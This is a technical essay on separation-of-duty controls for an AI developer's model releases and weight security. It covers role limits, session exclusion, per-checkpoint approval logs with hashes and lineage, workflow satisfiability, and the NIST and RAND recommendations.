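Requiring several approvals raises the minimum number of Approvers. A developer that requires two Approvers for each release needs three if it wants to be able to release when one is away. If it also needs two Trainers and two Evaluators, and no one may hold more than one of the three roles, it needs seven people in total. Minimums can be added this way only when the roles are mutually exclusive. Otherwise, the same two Research Leads could meet a minimum of two for both Evaluator and Approver.

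A minimum number of people in a role is harder to enforce than a maximum. If the maximum is five, software can block the addition of a sixth Approver, but it can't stop an Approver from resigning, and it may have no record that someone has left. It also shouldn't block removals, because if the security team suspects an Approver of working for an attacker, the team must be able to withdraw the role at once, even if too few Approvers remain. A minimum therefore works better as an alarm that prompts managers to appoint someone than as a rule that blocks changes. Gavrila and Barkley's tool has only a maximum.

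### Role cardinality in the models and the standard

Early models of role-based access control often limited how many people could hold a role. Ravi Sandhu's 1996 models included such limits, with the example of a department that has only one chairman. NIST's model at the time extended Sandhu's, and Gavrila and Barkley describe versions of it for the web, relational databases and Windows NT.

Jansen listed role cardinality among the core features but saw limited use for a cap on how many people hold a role, beyond cases such as a private role for one person. He thought a cap on how many people are *active* in a role at once was much more desirable, though harder to build. It would let several managers take turns in one position, or keep a company within its software license. For a sensitive role, a cap on how many people hold it is more useful. If 20 people take turns in a role that only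 one may use at a time, an attacker can still approach any of the 20.

The ANSI standard includes neither cap, so a product can conform fully to it without any way to limit the size of a role. The omission is a little surprising, because role cardinality already had a working implementation, which Ferraiolo and colleagues required of every feature, and Serban Gavrila worked on both the earlier tool and the proposed standard.

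A product may also let administrators set a limit without enforcing it. Ethyca's *Separation of Duties* shows how to allow at most three Owners, who have full access to the system. It also notes that the software stores such limits but does not yet enforce them when somebody assigns a role, so an administrator could still appoint a fourth Owner.

### How many people can reach the weights

The most specific recommendations on the number of people with access to model weights come from RAND. At its second security level, the whole relevant development team may have access, but that level is not meant to stop insiders. The third level is, and it has these limits:

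| Kind of access | Largest number of people |
|---|---|
| Running any code on the weights, on a system that limits how much data can leave | 100 |
| Working directly with the weights on an isolated network | 50 |
| Making copies of the weights | 20 |

The limits are stricter where theft would be easier. Each copy of the full weights also needs approval from several people, including a senior executive, so RAND limits both how many people may hold the role and what each of them can do alone.

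Even where the system limits how much each person can take out, the number of people matters, because several of them could each take part of the model. RAND suggests, for example, a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher and a hard limit of 50 accounts. At that rate, one thief would need more than 80 years to take a 1-terabyte model, but 50 working together would need 20 months. RAND also advises developers to assume that a useful copy could be a tenth of the full size or smaller. In that case, one thief would need about eight years at most, and 50 would need two months at most.

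These limits cap only how many people hold a role at one time. RAND recommends that permissions expire unless somebody renews them, which removes people who no longer need access. But if a developer gave permission to copy model weights to 20 different people each month, 240 people would have had it by the end of a year. Each would have had a chance to steal the weights, and could keep the copy after losing access.

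The figures rest on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and they particularly disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls drastically, for example to the "low tens". Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND argues that developers can avoid much of this conflict by giving researchers restricted ways to use the weights instead of the files themselves. Experience can't settle the disagreement yet, because no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights was known as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

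No frontier developer seems to have published how many of its own people can access its model weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that training takes many teams, which leaves "many people with access to the model weights". It describes a dedicated team that looks for ways to reduce access, but gives no number. Newer work does not give one either, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still relies on RAND's 2024 report when it calls for fewer authorized people.

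*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers report their defenses against insiders mainly to regulators, in confidence, because a malicious insider could exploit the details. That is a good reason not to publish which employees have access or how the controls work, but a weaker reason to withhold the total number of people with access. Publishing that number would help a thief little and would let outsiders compare a developer with RAND's limits.

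## Dynamic separation: roles that may not be active in the same session

A developer that can't spare a different person for every role may let Ann be a Trainer, an Evaluator and an Approver, but use session exclusion to keep her from using those roles in the same session. An administrator sets it up like static exclusion, by listing roles and choosing a threshold, but the computer applies the rule when a user activates a role instead of when an administrator assigns one.

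### The definition and the check

Ferraiolo and colleagues define the constraint as a pair (rs, n). Here rs is a set of roles, and n is a whole number that is at least 2 and no larger than the number of roles in rs. No session may have n or more roles of rs active. If A(s) is the set of roles active in session s, then every session must satisfy

|A(s) ∩ rs| < n,

where the left side is the number of roles from rs that are active in s. This short form comes from *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role-Based Access Control*. The standard's own formula is longer but equivalent.

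Suppose the developer replaces its static constraint with the session constraint ({Trainer, Evaluator, Approver}, 2) and assigns Ann to all three roles. When she asks to activate a role, the standard's procedure adds it only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The user, the role and the session exist.
2. The session belongs to that user.
3. The user holds the role, directly or through a senior role.
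4. The role is not already active in the session.
5. For every constraint (rs, n), fewer than n roles of rs would be active after the change.

Ann logs in with Trainer active and asks for Approver. The system denies the request because two of the listed roles would then be active, and the constraint allows at most one. She drops Trainer and asks again. Only one listed role would now be active, so the system activates Approver. No constraint lists Deployer, so she can have that role active alongside any of the others.

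The system applies the same count to the roles that are active by default when a user logs in. It also checks open sessions when an administrator creates a constraint, adds a role to it or changes its threshold. If Ann had the Trainer and Approver roles active in a session, the administrator would have to end that session before creating a constraint that forbids the pair.

### Counting inherited roles

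The fifth condition can miss permissions that come through a role hierarchy. Ferraiolo and colleagues leave vendors to decide whether activating a senior role also activates the roles below it. In their own version of the procedure, only the requested role joins the active set. Suppose Research Lead is senior to Evaluator and Approver, and Ann holds both Research Lead and Trainer:

| Ann activates | Listed roles the system counts | Permissions in her session |
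|---|---|---|
| Research Lead | None | evaluate, approve |
| Trainer as well | One (Trainer) | train, evaluate, approve |

Ann now has all three permissions in one session, and the system has found no violation. The *Critique* identifies this gap and recommends that activating a senior role also activate its junior roles. Ahn and Sandhu close the gap similarly in *The RSL99 Language for Role-Based Separation of Duty Constraints*, using formulas that count every role below an active one.

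When inherited roles are counted, Research Lead brings in two listed roles, so nobody can ever activate it. Static exclusion caused the same problem for this role. In *Role Activation Hierarchies*, Sandhu (1998) proposes separating the permissions of junior roles from the right to activate those roles, so that a senior role can give its holders the right without the permissions. In a shop where a manager may also work as a cashier, but never as both at once, the Manager role would let its holders switch to Cashier without including the cashier's permissions. Similarly, a Research Lead could activate Evaluator in one session and Approver in another, and the administrator would still have only one role to assign.

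Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu (2007) replied in *RBAC Standard Rationale* that much of the *Critique*'s analysis of hierarchies was moot, because the standard lets a user activate a junior role without activating the senior one. The standard does allow this, but the gap appears when a user activates the senior role. A developer should therefore try the two steps in the table on its own system.

### One person, several sessions

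Even with a perfect count, Ann can release a model by herself:

1. She opens a session as Trainer, trains a checkpoint and logs out.
2. She opens a session as Evaluator, records passing results for the checkpoint and logs out.
3. She opens a session as Approver and Deployer, approves the checkpoint and loads it onto the serving machines.

Each session has only one of the listed roles active, so the system allows every session. One person completes the release with three logins, which violates both the three-person policy and the train–approve policy. Adding Deployer to the constraint would only require her to log in a fourth time.

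Li and colleagues show that this weakness is part of the design. Each session has exactly one user, so a task that needs several people has to spread over several sessions. A constraint that applies to each session separately doesn't limit who opens the others. Li and colleagues conclude that such constraints do not enforce separation of duty, and leave them out of the rest of their analysis.

Under dynamic exclusion, using all m roles on a list takes at least m / (n − 1) sessions, by the same counting argument that gave a minimum number of people under static exclusion. This is a weaker protection, because opening another session is easier than recruiting another person into a fraud.

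### What session exclusion does achieve

Li and colleagues argue that the real motive for dynamic separation is least privilege, the principle that every user and program should work with only the permissions the job requires. The text of the standard supports this. Ferraiolo and colleagues write that the constraint helps because "each user has different levels of permission at different times", and that permissions should not last longer than the duty that requires them.

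They also intend dynamic separation for a narrower kind of conflict, between roles that are harmless when used separately but cause a problem when active together. In their example, a cashier's supervisor may approve corrections to a cashier's open cash drawer. One employee may hold both roles but must drop Cashier before activating Cashier Supervisor, which forces the employee to close the drawer first. Static exclusion could also keep the two roles apart, but they prefer the session rule because it gives the business more flexibility.

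Session exclusion works in the cashier example because changing roles requires closing the drawer, which ends the unfinished business. Training has no equivalent step. When Ann drops the Trainer role, the checkpoint she trained still exists, and she can approve it an hour later. The objection from Li and colleagues therefore rules out session exclusion as a way to enforce the train–approve policy, but the constraint can still be useful.

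The constraint protects against people and programs that get hold of one of Ann's sessions without her cooperation. Suppose she also holds a Storage Administrator role, which lets her copy and delete any checkpoint, and the developer adds that role to the constraint. Three kinds of accident or attack then do less damage:

- **A stolen session.** An attacker who takes over Ann's open training session can interfere with the run. The attacker can't use that session to approve a release or copy the other checkpoints.
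- **A mistaken command.** If Ann mistypes a command that clears out temporary files, it can delete only what a Trainer may delete, and the stored checkpoints survive.
- **Malicious code.** A training run uses a lot of software that other people wrote, and that software acts with the permissions of the session that started it. A malicious package in a training session has no permission to record an approval.

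Session exclusion helps more the less often Ann needs the sensitive role. Suppose she works 40 hours a week and spends one of them on approvals. If all her roles were active whenever she worked, malicious code in her session could approve a release during any of those 40 hours. Session exclusion limits it to the one hour she spends on approvals. The figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic for a role that few people use often.

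Ann could get the same protection by activating only one role at a time, which any system with sessions allows. The constraint forces her to do this even when she is in a hurry.

### One role at a time

An administrator who relies on session exclusion has to anticipate every dangerous combination of roles. The *Critique* therefore makes a case for systems that allow only one active role per session, and cites the Informix database and Security-Enhanced Linux as examples. In such a system, an administrator can find out what a session can do by looking at each role on its own, instead of every combination that users could activate.

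Forgetting a constraint is also less dangerous in a system that allows only one active role at a time. Combining two sets of permissions there requires creating a role that contains both, which is a visible act. Where several roles may be active, assigning Ann one more role silently lets her combine it with all her others, unless somebody remembers to add a constraint.

The standard requires that users be able to exercise several roles at once, which excludes systems that limit them to one at a time. In *RBAC Standard Rationale*, Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu defend this requirement. They expect that under a one-role limit, administrators would create large roles that cover a whole job, or users would have to log in and out many times a day. Some users might have a separate account for each role, which would make it harder to separate duties and hold people accountable. If users can combine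 roles, administrators can keep the roles small, and each user can activate only the ones a task needs.

An AI developer can get most of both benefits by putting all its sensitive roles into one constraint with n = 2. A user can then activate only one sensitive role at a time, along with any number of ordinary ones. As with static exclusion, someone has to add each new sensitive role to the constraint.

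### Limits per session and limits per user

Ann can also open two sessions at the same time, one as Trainer and one as Approver. Whether session exclusion should stop her depends on which of two versions the developer has. Ahn and Sandhu call them session-based and user-based dynamic separation of duty. The session-based version is the rule already given. For the user-based version, let A(u) be the set of all roles active in any of user u's open sessions, including the inherited ones. Every user must then satisfy

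|A(u) ∩ rs| < n.

| What Ann tries to do | Limit per session | Limit per user | Static exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use Trainer and Approver in one session | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Use them in two sessions that are open together | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Use them in two sessions, one after the other | Allowed | Allowed | Refused, unless an administrator changes her roles in between |

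Descriptions of the standard disagree about whether its dynamic separation rule applies only within a single session or also across sessions. Ferraiolo and colleagues write that the constraint applies to roles activated "within or across a user's sessions", but their formula covers each session separately. The *Critique* reads the rule as a limit on one session. Chadwick, Xu and colleagues, in *Multi-session Separation of Duties (MSoD) for RBAC*, read it as covering one or more sessions if the roles are active at the same time.

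An earlier NIST model has the opposite discrepancy. *A Role-Based Access Control Model and Reference Implementation Within a Corporate Intranet* (Ferraiolo, Barkley and Kuhn, 1999) describes a rule that applies to each user, so that a bank teller who also has an account at the bank, for example, may not act as teller and customer simultaneously. Its formula compares two different subjects (programs acting for users) and requires that they belong to different users if their active roles exclude each other. Taken literally, the formula does not forbid a single subject from having both roles active, although the surrounding text clearly does. A product could follow either formula exactly and leave out one of the two protections, so a buyer who wants both should test for both.

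A per-user limit is harder to build because the system has to know about all of a user's open sessions. The 1999 implementation ran on web servers and enforced the rule only within a single server, so the teller could have been active as a customer on another server at the same time. An AI developer may have separate logins for its training cluster, evaluation tools, approval system and storage. Unless these systems share a record of who is active in which role, a per-user limit works only within each one.

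The stricter rule can also keep Ann from activating Approver for weeks, if a long training run counts as an open Trainer session for her. The developer could avoid this by running long jobs under a machine account that has only Trainer permissions, and counting only the sessions in which Ann herself is working.

The limit per user adds almost no protection against a dishonest Ann, because she can close one session before opening the next. It does help against malicious code, because if her training and approval sessions are never open together, a program that has taken over one can't directly interfere with the other.

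### Separate storage and a fresh login

Keeping two roles out of the same session achieves little if the sessions can share files. Suppose one role can read a model's weights but not use the internet, another can use the internet but not read the weights, and a constraint forbids activating both in the same session. If the two kinds of session share a directory for temporary files, a program in the first can copy the weights there and a program in the second can send them out, even though no session has both roles active.

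Files can also carry an attack into a more sensitive session. Malicious code in Ann's training session could alter a script in her home directory. If her next Approver session runs the script, the code gets the approve permission.

Designers of military systems worked on the leak through shared files long ago. Sandhu describes systems that attach a security level to every file and every session. A session may read files at its own level or below. Under the strict rule, it may write only at its own level, so a program that has read a secret can't put it in an unclassified file. Sandhu shows that roles can reproduce this arrangement if each session may activate only one of the roles that permit writing. Session exclusion works against malicious programs in these systems because the rules on files keep secrets from leaking through storage.

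Those rules stop secrets from flowing down to less protected files, but they don't stop a secret session from reading, and perhaps running, a file that a lower session wrote. To protect approvals, the developer also needs a rule limiting what flows up. An Approver session should run only software that Trainers can't change, and should receive from training only the data it needs, such as the checkpoint's name and evaluation results.

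Switching roles must also require the person to be present. None of the five conditions in the standard's check depends on whether Ann is at the keyboard. A program in her training session could drop Trainer, activate Approver and record an approval within a second, without the system ever detecting more than one listed role active. The developer can prevent this by requiring fresh authentication whenever somebody activates a sensitive role, preferably through an action a program can't perform, such as touching a physical security key.

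Simon and Zurko (1997) observe in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* that systems often require authentication or a dialogue before a user takes on a role, and that explicit switching can be burdensome, so the list of sensitive roles should be short. Activating a sensitive role should also start a new session, because if the old session were changed instead, any program still running in it would gain the new permissions. Even this may not be enough if an attacker controls the user's laptop, since the attacker can wait until the user has touched the security key. Using a separate computer for approvals makes that attack much harder.

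### Where session exclusion fits

Simon and Zurko think static exclusion is too rigid for most organizations, because people often have legitimate reasons to act in two supposedly exclusive roles. At an AI developer, for example, an engineer may train models most of the time and administer storage one week in six, when they are on call. If the developer trusts the engineer with each role, it may reasonably accept the risk of one person holding both, and prevent the engineer from activating them in the same session to protect against accidents and outsiders.

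Session exclusion is enough if it would be acceptable for one honest person to do both jobs on the same day, in separate sessions. It is probably enough for the on-call engineer, provided that copying weights also requires a colleague's consent.

Session exclusion is also useful on top of static exclusion. Under smer({Trainer, Evaluator, Approver}, 2), an Approver may still be a Deployer. The developer can add the session constraint ({Approver, Deployer}, 2), so that an attacker who takes over an approval session can't use it to put the model into service. People who hold both roles keep them but need an extra login.

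Dynamic separation is the wrong choice when the purpose is to get a second person's judgment, because an Approver who trained the model has the same blind spots after logging out and in again. It also doesn't protect against an employee who wants to steal the weights and holds both of the roles the theft requires, because they can use the roles in separate sessions.

Separation is harder in small teams, such as the five-person team in which Ben is both an Evaluator and an Approver. Session exclusion would make him log in separately for each role, but he could still approve a model that only he had evaluated. To prevent this while letting him keep both roles, the access system has to record which checkpoints he worked on and keep that record after his session ends.

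## Separation for each checkpoint: whoever trained it may not approve it

An employee who approves travel expenses usually can't approve their own, but they keep the role and approve everyone else's. A similar rule would suit Ben, the Evaluator who is also an Approver.

Botha and Eloff, in *Separation of duties for access control enforcement in workflow environments*, state the rule for purchasing: "A person may not approve his or her own purchase order." In their design, a workflow engine (a program that takes a piece of work through its steps) opens a record for each order and notes who started it. When the order is ready for approval, the engine removes that person from the list of possible approvers. This is the simplest case of separation for a single item, because there are only two steps and the engine needs to record only one name. The same method suits any request that one colleague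 makes and another grants, such as a request for access under Anthropic's two-party control.

### Nash and Poland's rule

In 1990, Nash and Poland, in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, proposed a rule for work with any number of steps. A user may carry out a transaction on an item if both of these conditions hold:

1. The user has permission for that kind of transaction on that item.
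2. The user has carried out no other transaction on that item.

Their example is a purchasing department in which clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorize payment. In practice, an officer with nothing else to do will help enter a backlog of invoices, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one. But an officer never verifies an invoice he entered, and a supervisor never authorizes payment on one she verified. Static exclusion would forbid the useful help as well as these dangerous combinations.

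Under *per-checkpoint separation*, Ann may train one checkpoint and approve another, but she may not train and approve the same one. The rule still applies to her after she changes roles, because the record of what she trained remains.

Taken literally, the rule requires four people for every release, one for each step, which is one more than the three-person policy requires. A developer could instead apply the rule only to training, evaluating and approving, and let anyone with the Deployer role load the approved checkpoint. Three people would still have to take part, and no one could approve their own model.

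Under this rule, Ann and Ben can both train models and approve each other's, which gives each a reason to be lenient. Static exclusion would prevent this by keeping everyone who trains models out of the approving group.

### Which steps conflict

Simon and Zurko call Nash and Poland's rule object-based separation and compare it with two others. Under *operational* separation, one person's roles may not together cover all the steps of a task. Under *history-based* separation they may, but nobody may perform all the steps on the same item. The three rules give different answers about Ann:

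| Question | Operational | Object-based | History-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Ann hold all four release roles? | No | Yes | Yes |
| May she train and approve the same checkpoint? | Yes, if she lacks one of the other roles | No | Yes, if someone else performs another step |
| May she perform all four steps, each on a different checkpoint? | No | Yes | Yes |

Simon and Zurko prefer the history-based rule because it is flexible enough to let one person take a second action on an item where that makes sense. The rule is too loose for a release, because Ann could train, approve and deploy a checkpoint as long as someone else evaluated it.

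The developer can avoid this by listing the conflicting steps in pairs. *Specifying and Enforcing Constraints in Role-Based Access Control* (Crampton, 2003) gives a short notation for such pairs. The constraint (U, {p1, p2}, h) means that no user in the set U may ever use both permissions p1 and p2, where h stands for "historical". Each checkpoint needs three such constraints, one for each pair among train, evaluate and approve.

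An approval given before the evaluation is worthless, so order matters too. Simon and Zurko include order in the separation rule. Crampton leaves it out, arguing that the application enforces it, since a finance program is unlikely to issue a check that nobody has raised. This argument is reasonable for releases too, because the approval system in the four-role example already rejects checkpoints without evaluation results.

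### Recording who did what

Any of these rules except the operational one requires a memory of past actions. An early mechanism came from Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, who attached a short expression to each object. For a checkpoint it might read:

train • Trainer; evaluate • Evaluator; approve • Approver; deploy • Deployer

When Ann trains the checkpoint, her name replaces "Trainer", and the system won't let her perform any later step on it. By the time the model is in service, the expression lists who performed each step. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, stresses how closely this resembles paper controls, where a form might have a box for each signature.

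Ordinary access control checks that a person has a permission. This mechanism must also check that the same person has not performed an earlier step. Ammann and Sandhu (1992) had to extend a general model of access control to implement it in *Implementing Transaction Control Expressions by Checking for Absence of Access Rights*.

The standard role-based model has the same gap, because its roles and sessions describe what a person could do, while Nash and Poland's rule depends on what the person did. Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr argue in *A temporal-logic extension of role-based access control covering dynamic separation of duties* that the model can't express the rule if there are fewer roles than permissions. The closest translation would forbid a user to activate roles that together permit two steps on the same checkpoint. But then nobody could activate a Research Lead role that permits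 both evaluating and approving, because that role alone would violate the restriction.

Finer roles don't solve the problem. With 1,000 checkpoints and four steps there are 4,000 permissions, such as "approve checkpoint 17". If there are fewer than 4,000 roles, at least one role must carry two of these permissions. There are two possibilities:

- Both permissions concern the same checkpoint. Anyone with the role can then perform two steps on it.
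- They concern different checkpoints, for instance "approve checkpoint 17" and "evaluate checkpoint 18". Ann should be free to train 17 and evaluate 18. To evaluate 18 she needs this role, which also lets her approve 17.

With 4,000 roles, an administrator would have to decide in advance who does what to every checkpoint, which defeats the purpose of having roles.

Mossakowski and colleagues fix this by adding a record of executed operations, in which exec(u, s, c) is true if user u has performed step s on checkpoint c. The rule is then that no user may perform two different steps on the same checkpoint, so exec(u, s1, c) and exec(u, s2, c) can't both be true unless s1 = s2. Simon and Zurko picture the record as a three-dimensional table of users, actions and targets, with one bit in each cell. For 3,000 employees, four steps and 1,000 checkpoints, it takes only 12 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes.

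Chadwick and colleagues designed constraints that use such a record. Their motivating example is a bank cashier who has become an auditor by the time of the annual audit. A *multi-session* constraint lists roles or privileges, a threshold, and a "business context" within which the system counts. For the release it could be

MMEP({train, approve}, 2, "Family=!, Checkpoint=!"),

where MMEP stands for "multi-session mutually exclusive privileges". Nobody may use two of the listed privileges in the same context, however many sessions they open. The exclamation mark makes the system count separately for each model family and each checkpoint. With "Checkpoint=*" it would count across all checkpoints of a family, so anyone who had trained one of them could approve none of them.

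The constraint can also list roles, but listing privileges is safer here because creating a new role with the same approve permission doesn't bypass the constraint. Listing the same privilege twice, as in {approve, approve}, means that two approvals must come from two different people.

Chadwick and colleagues let policy writers specify the first and last tasks of a context, so that the system can delete the history when the work is over. A checkpoint has no obvious last task, so the developer should keep the history as long as it keeps the checkpoint.

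### The procedure for a release

The log has to identify each checkpoint reliably, so it should record a cryptographic hash of the checkpoint file and not rely on its name. Anyone who can write to the storage can put different weights under an old name. The hash is a short number computed from the file's contents. The same contents always give the same hash, and there is no practical way to construct two different files with the same hash.

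Suppose Ben asks to approve a checkpoint. The release system does the following:

1. It computes the hash of the checkpoint's files itself.
2. It checks that Ben has the approve permission.
3. It checks that the log for this hash contains the steps that must come first, here training and evaluation.
4. It looks for Ben's name in the log for this hash, and refuses if he has performed a conflicting step.
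5. Otherwise it records the approval and adds Ben's name, the step and the time to the log.

The last two steps must run as one indivisible operation. Otherwise, Ben could submit an evaluation and an approval at the same moment, and both could pass the check before either reached the log. Names in the log must also identify people, not accounts.

The serving machines hash the weights again when they load a model, and accept it only if the log has an approval for that exact hash. If somebody alters the weights after the approval, the hash no longer matches and the machines refuse the file.

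### Descendants, copies and large runs

A hash identifies one set of files, but developers build models from other models. Suppose Ann trains a base model and Ben fine-tunes it (trains it a little further on new examples). The new checkpoint has a new hash, and its log contains only Ben's name, so Ann could approve it although she did nearly all of its training.

The log therefore has to record lineage, meaning the hash of each checkpoint from which somebody made this one. Let D(c) be the people who worked directly on checkpoint c. The set of its trainers is then

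T(c) = D(c) ∪ T(p1) ∪ … ∪ T(pm),

where p1 to pm are its parents. Usually there is only one parent, but a checkpoint made by averaging two others has two. In the example T(c) contains both Ann and Ben, so neither may approve.

T(c) can only grow from one generation to the next, and after a few years it may include everyone who understands the model well enough to approve it. The developer could stop tracing at the last ancestor that passed an independent evaluation and approval, because somebody has already checked the older work. But if a flaw survived that check, the person who introduced it could end up approving a later checkpoint that still contains it.

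If the case for releasing a model relies on tests of an earlier snapshot, the approval should cite that snapshot's hash, and the people who ran those tests should count as evaluators of the released model.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and runs faster. A quantized copy has a new hash, so the serving machines will reject it even if the original is approved. That is the right default, because rounding the weights can change how the model behaves.

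In Nash and Poland's design, each item has a label with a space for each kind of transaction. The space holds either the name of the person who performed the transaction or a marker such as "not yet executed". If a change to the data invalidates earlier transactions, the system resets their entries to that marker. For a quantized copy, the system would reset the evaluation and approval entries, keep the trainers' names, and add the name of the person who made the copy.

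The evaluation of the converted copy may be shorter than the original one. To rule out a swapped file, a second person can run the same conversion on the approved checkpoint and compare hashes, if the conversion program gives identical output each time. Matching hashes prove where the copy came from, but somebody still has to test how it behaves.

The rule is harder to apply to a run with fifty contributors, because it is unclear who "trained" the model. If only the engineer who launched the run is logged as the trainer, the other forty-nine can approve their own work. Logging everyone who changed the code, data, rewards or settings may exclude most of the people able to judge the result. The longer list is still better, since a developer needs few Approvers and can keep some of them out of each run. The system should compile the list from records of changes, because people forget small contributions.

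A long list also lets a dishonest Trainer with an accomplice among the Approvers disqualify all the others. He can ask each of them to make a small fix to the training code, so that the log names them as contributors and only the accomplice may approve. The developer can respond by reviewing late additions to the list and choosing the Approver at random from those still eligible. Simon and Zurko report that Clark and Wilson suggested random selection so that collusion would be safe only by chance.

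Organizations can also rely less on the list of contributors. Nash and Poland describe a handheld device, the RGL250, that banks used to authenticate payment instructions. Clerks could enter a payment without giving their names, but two officers had to authorize it, one from the Green team and one from the Yellow team. A developer that can't say exactly who contributed to a run could similarly require approvals from two separate groups whose members don't train models.

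### A release that nobody can finish

A rule that excludes people can exclude everyone. Consider a small team in which Ana and Chen may train, Ana and Ben may evaluate, and only Ben may approve. Each step needs a different person. There are four ways to fill the steps:

| Trains | Evaluates | Approves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Ana | Ben | Works |
| Chen | Ben | Ben | Ben would perform two steps |
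| Ana | Ana | Ben | Ana would perform two steps |
| Ana | Ben | Ben | Ben would perform two steps |

Only one assignment of people to the three steps works. If Ana trains the model, the procedure allows it because the log is empty. Ben is then the only person who may evaluate the model, and after he does, nobody may approve it. The same happens if Chen trains it and Ben evaluates it, so the release can be blocked even though every step followed the rule.

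Nash and Poland describe this problem occurring during lunch breaks, when only one authorized person might be in the office. Their solution lets another authorized user redo an earlier step and take over that step's entry in the label, like crossing out one person's signature on a document so that another can sign instead.

This lets the release go ahead if Chen trained the model and Ben evaluated it, because Ana can repeat the evaluation and Ben can then approve the release. It doesn't help if Ana trained the model, because she can't evaluate her own work. If Chen repeated the training, he would almost certainly produce different weights, with a new hash and a new log, and the developer would have paid for two training runs.

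Before allowing someone to take a step, the system should check that the people who would still be eligible can complete the remaining steps. If each remaining step needs a different person, a theorem Philip Hall proved in 1935 gives an exact test. The steps can all be completed if and only if, for every group of them, the number of people eligible for at least one step in the group is no smaller than the number of steps. For example, if Ana trained the checkpoint, only Ben would be eligible to evaluate or approve it, leaving one person for two steps. The system should therefore refuse her request to start training.

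Hiring Dina as a second Approver helps even more, because four assignments then work instead of one, and no sequence of permitted choices can block the release. The team can also finish if any one of the four people is away. In *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem*, Bergé, Crampton and colleagues (2016) call this ability to finish despite absences "resiliency", and describe a tension between protecting resources and keeping them available.

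### The workflow satisfiability problem

Checking in advance whether the work can be finished is called the *workflow satisfiability problem*. *Tight Lower Bounds for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (Gutin and Wahlström, 2015) defines it with a set of steps S, a set of users U, a list A(s) of the users authorized for each step s, and a set of constraints. A *plan* is a function π that assigns a user π(s) to each step s. The problem is to find out whether some plan assigns every step to an authorized user and satisfies every constraint. In the example, the only such plan is π(train) = Chen, π(evaluate) = Ana, π(approve) = Ben.

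Hall's test is fast, but it applies only when every step needs a different person. If only some pairs of steps must be done by different people, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. According to *Iterative Plan Construction for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2013), Wang and Li proved this with the same coloring problem that makes exclusive pairs of roles hard to check, with steps as the points instead of roles.

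The number of steps is usually small, though, which makes the problem much easier. Bergé and colleagues cite a real process for granting loans that has 13 steps. One algorithm handles rules that limit how many of the listed steps one person may perform, which include every "different person" rule here. Its running time is about 2ᵏ for k steps, multiplied by a factor that grows only moderately with the number of users. For four steps, 2ᵏ is 16. *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2012) adds that in an important special case, a computer can quickly shrink the problem until it has no more users than steps.

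Some rules remove this advantage. *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Workflow Satisfiability in the Presence of Seniority Constraints* (2012) concludes that if one person must outrank another, such as an Approver over a Trainer, no algorithm of this kind exists unless a standard assumption of complexity theory is false. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) still relies on that assumption.

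Other results in this literature have lost their support. Gutin and Wahlström showed that nobody could substantially improve on 2ᵏ unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about satisfiability problems, was false. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026, Anthropic in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many such limits survive in a slightly weaker form under an older hypothesis. Faster checks are still not expected, because Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any input that could fit in a computer.

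A developer with four release steps can use an exhaustive search too. With 40 Trainers, 10 Evaluators, 5 Approvers and 20 Deployers, there are 40 × 10 × 5 × 20 = 40,000 possible plans. A computer can check them all in a fraction of a second, so the system can repeat the search whenever somebody asks to perform a step.

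## Which duties to separate to protect the model weights

Per-checkpoint separation does little to prevent theft, because stealing the weights can take a single step. To prevent it, a developer needs a separation policy with *k* = 2, under which no one can obtain a readable copy of the weights alone.

Suppose the developer keeps its checkpoints encrypted in central storage and gives people temporary access on request. One person could still get a readable copy in at least four ways:

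- Request access and approve the request.
- Copy the encrypted files and fetch the key that opens them.
- Assign themselves a role that already has access.
- Use a training job to read checkpoints that belong to somebody else.

Each of these combines two duties that the developer could give to different people. A thief who administers the logs can erase the record of having copied the weights, although administering the logs doesn't itself give anyone a copy.

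### What NIST requires

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes AC-5, Separation of Duties, which requires each organization to decide and document which duties need separating, and then to set people's access accordingly. In the guidance, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties*, NIST names only one specific pair of duties to separate: security staff who administer access control should not also administer audit functions, which include the logs. It also advises dividing business and support functions among different people or roles, and having different people carry out system support.

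NIST adds that violations can span several systems, so an organization should consider all its systems together. For example, Ann might administer storage in a cloud provider's console and logs in an internal tool, and neither system would detect a conflict.

A separate control, AC-3(2), requires two authorized people to approve any privileged command the organization selects. This is called dual authorization or two-person control. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion less likely. It also tells organizations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when someone must act immediately to protect the public or the environment.

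AC-5 limits which duties a person has, while dual authorization limits what they can do alone within those duties. Two storage administrators with the same role can satisfy dual authorization by approving each other's commands. A developer needs both controls because some duties are dangerous only when one person holds them together, and others include an act too dangerous for one person to do alone.

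Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) build on NIST's catalogue in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft that describes how a developer could withstand the most capable states. SL5 is the highest of RAND's five security levels. They quote the dual-authorization control in full, but their access-control section has no entry for AC-5, the separation-of-duties control. They probably left it out because this first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. They expect SL5 to need most controls from existing high-security baselines, and NIST's high baseline includes AC-5.

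### Requesting and approving access

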